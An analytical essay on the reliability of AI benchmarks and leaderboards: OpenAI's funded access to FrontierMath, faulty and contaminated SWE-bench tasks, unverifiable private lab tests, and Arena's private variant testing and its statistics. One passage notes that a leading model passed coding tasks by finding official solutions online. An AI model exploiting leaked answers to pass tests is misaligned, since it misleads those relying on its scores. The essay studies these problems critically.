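On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's funding of the test became public only then. A new version of Epoch AI's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, revealed that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding either. Epoch AI had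 made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch AI set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could read every question and every solution, except the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to name OpenAI as its funder. It asked before the benchmark was announced in November, and OpenAI agreed in time for the o3 launch.

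Epoch AI's accounts of the secrecy differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI first replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the source of the money. According to the later statement, Epoch AI had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor without naming it, as it did to some of the mathematicians. OpenAI's contract therefore explains why contributors weren't told the sponsor's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling many of them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

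Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Readers wanted the promise in writing, and one of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. A lab can also benefit from the problems without training on them. If it tests many experimental models on them, it can see which changes raise the score and keep those. A competitor that sees only Epoch AI's score for each finished model can't do this. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

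When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and it scored 10%, as *Nobody's Perfect* reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 exceeded 25% in "aggressive" settings that used a lot of computing. OpenAI may also have used a better harness, and it ran an early set of 180 problems whereas Epoch AI ran 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests, so it can't say how much each difference mattered. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's, as *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out. The advertised scores were a poor guide to Epoch AI's results with the same models, but a gap like this can arise without cheating.

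Labs don't usually overstate their scores this much. Epoch AI tested models released between 2023 and 2025 on the GPQA science questions, and most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. That comparison would miss contamination, though, because a model that had memorised the answers would do well in both tests.

### Did OpenAI's models do better on the problems it could see?

While the 25% score was still unverified, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that it was probably genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. The economist Paul Romer disagreed, arguing in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a company can benefit from a lie that misleads people just long enough for the company to win its market. He also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI test o3 independently.

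Romer's criticism of the planned held-out set was better. OpenAI was going to receive those 50 questions without the solutions, and a company that can read a question can pay a mathematician to answer it. Epoch AI fixed this for some of the harder problems that it added later, known as Tier 4. It kept 20 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems from OpenAI entirely. If OpenAI's models had benefited from its access, they should do better on the problems it has than on the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the results for two of them:

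| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much worse on the problems OpenAI has than on those held out from it. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and five of those were held-out problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI has.

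In Tiers 1–3 the gap went the other way, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so Epoch AI is right to call it statistically insignificant. But the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data can't rule out a large advantage either. Results for rival labs' models on the same two groups would help, because every lab's models should show a similar gap if the groups differ only in difficulty.

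OpenAI's and Epoch AI's own statements show that OpenAI paid for the test, kept its role quiet until it had a record to announce, and had access that no competitor had. OpenAI is only suspected of training on the problems or using them to steer o3's development, and the Tier 4 results are weak evidence against both suspicions. Branford and Kraft concede that deliberate misconduct is hard to prove, but their claim that the two organisations' behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" is still too strong.

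Epoch AI has since accepted a lab's money on better terms. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem out of 48. (Connection errors affected eight of the others, most of which Epoch AI counted as wrong.)

Errors in the problems were a bigger flaw in the early scores than anything OpenAI is known to have done. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a second version of FrontierMath was released in June 2026, after Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI had previously known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's money caused the errors. But keeping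 the problems secret so that models can't memorise the answers also hides them from outside mathematicians who might notice mistakes.

Models from OpenAI, the funder, don't always lead on the corrected version. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name later in 2026, gives Astra a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, about two problems ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model.

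### OpenAI endorses two coding tests and drops both

OpenAI has also told other labs which coding test to use, and has twice changed its mind. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. It released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Labs, including OpenAI, soon routinely reported scores on it when they launched models, though OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks.

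In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the task never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out.

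About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all of them were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But OpenAI checked only tasks that its own model did not reliably solve. Such an audit is good at finding correct answers that the tests reject but can easily miss wrong answers that they accept.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce parts of some official fixes, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

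OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test from Scale AI, in which Meta holds a large stake. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, moved its public dashboard to the same test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

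### Self-correction or self-interest?

The generous reading is that OpenAI checked its own work and published embarrassing results. It had built SWE-bench Verified, and it found faults in tasks its own reviewers had approved. It also named its own model among the contaminated ones. Five months later, it admitted that the benchmark's replacement was flawed too.

Other groups found similar problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many solutions that SWE-bench Verified accepts. Anthropic, which had less reason to agree with OpenAI, acknowledged in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch that its own checks had flagged possible memorisation on both benchmarks (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

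The suspicion that OpenAI withdrew its support for strategic reasons rests mainly on timing. Anthropic's models led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, according to METR. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro the next month. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* had already suggested a possible strategic motive for the earlier withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified, because a contaminated test can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones.

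The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic led SWE-bench Verified most of the time, OpenAI would probably have retired it during an Anthropic lead whatever its motives. Labs also tend to inspect a test closely when scores approach the maximum, and some company will always be in front at that point. OpenAI also still reports some tests that it loses. Its launch tables for Astra include Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, and Artificial Analysis's overall index, where Astra trailed the same model by 4.5 points.

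As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, which is a better reason for complaint. Fable 5's score works out to about 587 tasks passed, roughly 159 more than GPT-5.5. The 200 to 249 tasks that OpenAI judged to be broken could in principle account for all of that lead or none of it. Anyone with the list of broken tasks and each model's results could find out in minutes.

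Fable 5's score shows that a model can pass some of the broken tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 that OpenAI's agents and researcher rejected as broken. Some of those tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. Others may have been easy for a model that had memorized the official solution or found it online, as one leading model did on this benchmark when it had access to GitHub. Removing the broken tasks could therefore either raise or lower a score.

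The audits were probably right about the tests, whatever OpenAI's motives were, but the conflict of interest affects which tests a lab audits and when. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after its contamination check, warning that the test wasn't perfect, but audited it thoroughly only after other labs had begun to rely on it. If OpenAI had done that audit before recommending the test, or said in advance what would make it abandon the test, critics would have had less reason to wonder whether Anthropic's lead influenced its decision.

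### Tests that nobody outside can run

OpenAI concluded that labs need more private tests, and in February 2026 it cited its own GDPval as an example. Experts in various professions write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the answers. This reduces the risk of contamination and of a badly written automatic check, but it also leaves readers dependent on OpenAI.

Labs now often announce scores on tests they wrote and keep private, so outsiders can't check the results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on a new test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and no information about what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Anthropic's launch of Opus 4.7 included an "internal autonomous agentic coding evaluation" that compared the model only with Anthropic's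 previous one. Anthropic warned in a caption that the results might not represent token use in interactive coding. Cursor, which sells a code editor, led its announcement of the Composer 2.5 model in May with scores on its own CursorBench.

A lab has good reasons to keep private tests for its own models. It needs to know whether a new model is better than the last one, and a private test is harder to contaminate. Leaving out competitors also removes the temptation to make them look bad. But the lab still wants its new model to beat the old one, because it is selling the new one. It can also tune a model against its private test for months, or write a new test if the old one shows no progress.

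A lab can drop an internal test as easily as it introduced it. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra omit both Expert-SWE and GDPval, so readers couldn't tell from the announcement whether Astra had improved on GPT-5.5's 73.1%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as scores close to the maximum, but readers can't tell that from a bad result.

The same tables include scores for a competitor on other internal tests. On a set of database migration tasks, Astra scored 63.9%, Fable 5.1 57.8%, Fable 5 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%. On internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9%, Fable 5 34.7% and Sol 30.5%. So OpenAI published results in which Anthropic's models beat Sol, its previous best model, but Astra, the model it was launching, came first on both tests.

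### When the publisher's product doesn't win

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published a test in June 2026 whose results are harder to attribute to self-interest. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each. The test measures whether a maintainer would accept the code, so it grades style and restraint as well as correctness. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that misses one scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for the other requirements it meets.

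Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first on the 50 hardest tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The announcement gave no scores for a Cognition model. Cognition later added one, swe-2. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which copies Cognition's data, listed it seventh on the 100-task version on 5 October, even though it ran in Cognition's own harness. In the market for AI code reviewers, by contrast, each vendor's product won that vendor's own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to FrontierCode 2.0.

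Ranking a rival first probably hurts Cognition less than it would hurt a lab, because Devin can run on other companies' models, such as Claude and GPT, and improves when they do. Cognition also has friendly relations with the labs it ranks. Silas Alberti, a senior Cognition executive and one of the benchmark's authors, praises Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement. None of this shows that Cognition favours anyone, but its main commercial interest may be something other than ranking first.

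A publisher can also favour its own product without putting it first. Suppose that on a fair sample of programming work, a rival's model would score 70%, a third company's 55% and the publisher's own 50%. The publisher instead picks the kinds of tasks its engineers know best, and the scores are 66%, 54% and 60%. The test looks honest because the rival still wins, but the rival's lead over the publisher has shrunk from 20 points to 6, and the publisher has overtaken the third company. A rival in first place is good evidence against the crudest kind of rigging, but little evidence against smaller distortions further down the table.

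FrontierCode involves many judgments that could have this effect. In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but Lu and colleagues count this as a blocker, so the solution failed. The rule is sensible because a later change to the function would apply only to the first line. Another evaluator might have deducted a few points instead of giving a zero, which would have given models with different habits less of an advantage.

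Maintainers write the criteria, which gives some protection, but a Cognition researcher reviews every task and Devin helps look for loopholes. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check these decisions. Lu and colleagues also overstate their quality control. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, but in another they use the same 81% for errors of every kind, compared with "other leading benchmarks". They conclude that theirs is the most accurate ranking available.

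Labs can also influence the result. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and not create too many test files. The benchmark directly grades several of these behaviours. OpenAI says that the wording resembles what Astra receives in Codex and that nobody optimised it for the test. Even with the instruction, Astra scored 53.3% on the 100-task version, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% and Fable 5 at 53.5%.

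One way to look for bias in a company's choice of tasks is to check whether its model does unusually well on the company's own test. On OpenAI's internal database tasks, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 6.1 points. On the four other coding tests with scores for both models in OpenAI's table, Astra's lead ranged from 0.9 to 6.7 points. The lead on the internal test is near the top of that range but doesn't stand out. But OpenAI also chose which tests to put in the table, so this comparison could miss a bias that affected the whole selection.

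## What happens when companies can test in private and publish the best result?

Labs choose which benchmarks to put in an announcement. On some leaderboards they can also test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. The best-documented case is Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes and began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena.

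### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models, then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle. A famous brand can't sway voters because the vote is blind, and Arena throws out conversations in which the user asks a model to identify itself.

Arena can't simply count wins, since a model that met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and games. Each AI model *i* has a strength π_i, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

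P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A beats B in 75% of their battles and B beats C in two-thirds of theirs, their strengths are in the ratio 6:2:1. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

The published Arena Score puts these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of battles, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%.

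Each score has an uncertainty interval because the votes are only a sample. If opponents are equally strong and ties are ignored, the standard error after *n* votes is about 347/√n points, or roughly 10 points after 1,200 votes and 5 after 4,800.

Arena also corrects for biases it finds in the votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena noticed two in May 2026, in battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. The votes favored the model on the left and any model from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

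### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a new Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on Arena. But the version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to rank the downloadable version too and update its rules.

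People use a leaderboard to choose between models they can get, but the second-place score belonged to a version they couldn't download. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on Arena, so it didn't hide the difference completely, and nobody has suggested that the votes were fake.

Arena now sets conditions for companies that want a public score before a model's general release. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also release the model within two weeks and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the company breaks any of these promises, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test it again.

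### An audit led by a ranked company

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated Arena much more broadly. They combined records of 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

The lead authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranked. They disclose this, and write that they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users too rarely. Cohere's latest model ranked 19th at the time, as The Logic reported, so the company stood to gain if people trusted the ranking less. Other authors came from universities and from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that makes its own open models.

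To count private variants, the team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google. All 27 of Meta's appeared in March, just before the Llama 4 launch. Arena's separate ranking for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. Reka, a smaller company, had one private variant, and academic labs had none. The models' answers can be wrong, so these counts are approximate. Because the three months led up to that launch, Meta may also look more unusual than it would over a whole year.

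None of these companies had to publish the scores of its private variants. In its conference abstract, *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't name Meta but adds that the provider with 27 variants then published a model that ranked second. It isn't known how many of the 27 were candidates for that entry, and some may have been early versions of other Llama 4 models.

The team suspects the practice began earlier. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead back a day later. Developing a new model takes more than a week, so Google had probably been testing more than one model at a time.

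#### Who gets the votes and the data

Arena shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3% on any day. Showing a model more often makes its score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it.

The larger advantage is access to data. A company that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt users send to that model, while the developer of a model hosted by someone else could request only 20% of that model's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. If the other 119 models were all proprietary, a proprietary model received on average about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times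 as much as a fully open-source one. These differences per model are much smaller than the differences in totals, which partly reflect how many models the big labs submit.

Old prompts help predict new ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts in the team's December 2024 sample, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To test how much Arena data helps a model, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's organisers published. GPT-4o judged the responses.

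| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and this increase is the paper's often-repeated "112%". If Arena's voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement would equal about 200 points, far more than a company could gain by picking a variant that scored well by chance.

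A model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on a multiple-choice exam like MMLU. Singh and colleagues therefore infer too much when they take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to please Arena's users without improving in general. Tests on chat requests from another source would have shown whether the gain was specific to Arena.

#### Models that disappear

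Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, usually without announcement. The removal rate was somewhat higher for open-weight models (87.8%) and fully open-source models (89%) than for proprietary ones (80%).

Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model treats old and new battles as the same contest. The team simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the mix of tasks shifted halfway through and D stayed in, the ranking was correct. When D left at that point, its earlier losses still counted but it could not offset them with later wins, and all four models ended up in the wrong order.

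A second simulation produced wrong rankings when some groups of models were rarely or never compared with each other. Both simulations show what could go wrong, using win rates the team chose to make the problem visible. Neither measures how far off Arena's real scores were. Arena's actual mix of prompts did change, however, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

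#### One model entered twice

The team also tested private submissions directly. In March 2025 it gave Arena two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without saying they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The intervals, roughly 1030 to 1073 and 1046 to 1088, overlap heavily. Two copies of one model would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four, so the result is ordinary noise. It still supports the paper's argument, because a company that keeps the higher-scoring of two copies would get a score about 6 points too high on average.

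The team then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. These intervals also overlap slightly, but if the versions were equally good, a gap of 38 points or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained, and if the team picked them from several readings, chance would produce such a gap more often.

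### The best of 27

Suppose a company tests *N* equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If luck gives each measured score a standard deviation of σ points, the published score will be too high by c_N × σ on average, where c_N is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | c_N | Expected error if σ = 10 | Expected error if σ = 5 |
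|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the standard deviation and cut that error to about 10 points. The first few extra variants add the most error. Three variants produce about 40% as much as 27, so limiting companies to three would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

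In practice, variants usually differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is real. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck again has a standard deviation of 10. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the highest of 27 should be about 45 points above the average. About 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. If Arena collects four times as many votes, the part due to luck falls to about 2 points, but the real part rises slightly, to 39, because the company can pick the best variant more reliably.

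More votes therefore can't remove most of the benefit of private testing, and it isn't obvious that they should. If the company releases the winning variant, its customers get a model that people on Arena really prefer. The objection is that access is unequal, since a rival that submits one model can't choose among variants. The variant Arena's voters like best may also be worse at other work. In the Maverick case, customers who downloaded the model didn't get the winning variant.

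### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed many of the paper's findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its best objection was to the paper's Figure 7, which showed how much a company could gain by testing more variants. Arena said the graph showed a gain of 100 points when the true effect was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

The paper's latest version, from May 2025, gives this gain as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The figure in the box is probably left over from the first version, because the main text describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, and Arena had objected that the original simulation used neither.

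Both figures depend on how much the team assumed the variants would differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Luck contributes only 6 points after 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from assumed differences in quality. Arena made this argument in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and added that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

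Arena's own figure of 11 points looks about right. The formulas above give 14 for the same conditions, but they ignore ties, which make scores slightly more precise. However, Arena picked favourable conditions, assuming in its technical note that each model has at least 3,000 votes. According to the reply, Arena had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, when the best of 27 equal variants would score about 16 points too high. At the current minimum of 1,000 votes, the error would be about 22 points, though Arena typically waits for more votes. In the crowded part of the table where Cohere's identical copies landed, 16 points could raise a model three or four places.

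#### Do fresh votes wash out the luck?

Arena's second argument is that a lucky score doesn't last, because new users keep voting on the model after its release. This is correct, but how fast the error shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from private testing, and its policy implies that it does. If so, a score that was 16 points too high after 2,000 private votes would still be 8 points too high after 2,000 public votes, and about 3 points too high after 8,000. The error is largest on launch day, when the company is most likely to advertise the model's rank.

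Arena could remove the luck immediately by restarting the vote count at release. It has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It didn't give a reason in the changelog.

Restarting the count wouldn't help if the released model differed from the tested one. Arena replied that it has always published results only for publicly available models. But its statement about Maverick, a few weeks earlier, shows that this had not worked in practice.

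#### Was the testing open to everyone?

Arena denied giving big labs special treatment. It wrote that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that larger labs submitted more because they built more. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI.

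In the same reply, Arena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy wasn't explicit. Even if the opportunity was open to all, a small lab could easily have overlooked it. Singh and colleagues count four private Cohere models, all from their own experiment, and write that Cohere had never tested privately before. Arena's count of nine may include models outside the main ranking, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

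#### The other objections

Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the 112% improvement isn't an improvement on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard by noting that its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that figure comes from models in general. GPT-4o might rate a model trained specifically on Arena conversations more highly than people would, and then the correlation would no longer be a reliable guide to how the model would do on Arena.

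Another dispute was mostly about what counts as an "open" model. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not 8.8%. The latest version of the paper reports open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and the two figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Singh and colleagues accepted some corrections but kept their main conclusion. The May 2025 version of their paper includes the intervals for the identical copies, which Arena had accused them of omitting. In their slides for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues still described companies as "handpicking scores". They supported this with the Cohere experiment and a simulation of two rival companies instead of the disputed graph. Cohere had another reason to play down the ranking, since its co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that Arena doesn't show whether a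 model suits the business customers Cohere wants.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopts one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and let nobody withdraw one | Not adopted: the company gets private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
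| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted: companies may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena may retire a model that has a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions for "overall user experience" |
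| List every model that Arena removes | Adopted: Arena keeps a public list |

In July 2025, Arena made the change to its sampling more useful by giving extra weight to battles between models that rarely appear. This prevents the models sampled most often from dominating the fit. The weighting also widened the intervals, so more models now share a rank. But the policy still doesn't say how large the exceptions for user experience can be. Arena has since deleted the example in the April 2026 text, which was more frequent battles for new and leading models.

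Companies that test unreleased models still have a data advantage, because Arena shares conversations with them to help improve those models. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited this to samples of up to 20% of the votes, but the current text has no figure. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80% of battles.

In September 2025, Arena began labeling the score of any model that had gone through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes. This rule is broader than the one Arena had promised in its reply to the paper, which would have applied only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. It is also vaguer, because Arena had promised to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes.

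A company can therefore still test 27 variants, see all the results and release the best. Readers can see from the label that the score may change, but they can't tell whether the model was the only candidate or the luckiest of 27. Arena has a fair reason to keep failed variants' scores private, because companies might stop bringing early models, which users enjoy trying, if every failure became public. Publishing only the number of variants would avoid most of that problem. Singh and colleagues also suggested this, but Arena's policy doesn't require it.

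### Lucky winners on fixed benchmarks

Private selection is possible on any leaderboard that lets companies decide what to submit, including those with fixed questions. Outsiders never learn how many variants a company tested. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, by the statisticians Yang and Chen (September 2026), therefore calculates the most variants a company could have tested with its published lead still being convincing evidence that it has a better model than its rival.

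The effect of publishing only the best result depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed benchmark, related models tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores vary together and picking the highest one benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same safety margin as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On Arena, variants face different prompts and voters, so chance probably affects their scores more independently.

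They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers in its first version. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested anything in private. The first-place model had one of the three convincing leads. If the privately tested variants were moderately similar, that lead would remain convincing with up to 17 hidden attempts, or up to eight with a stricter allowance for uncertainty in the other inputs. A fourth-place model on the leaderboard's second version had a larger lead, which passed every check even with 27 hidden attempts.

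Yang and Chen chose the number 27 because of Meta's tests on Arena. They have no evidence that anyone did the same on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and they stress that failing their test isn't evidence of hidden testing. Their results also depend on their statistical assumptions. When they treated MMLU's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the units that vary by chance, the measured similarity within one family of models doubled from 0.46 to 0.92.

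The leader's score is probably too high even if every company submits one model and hides nothing, because the model in first place is likely to be lucky as well as good. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had attempted the 500 coding tasks.

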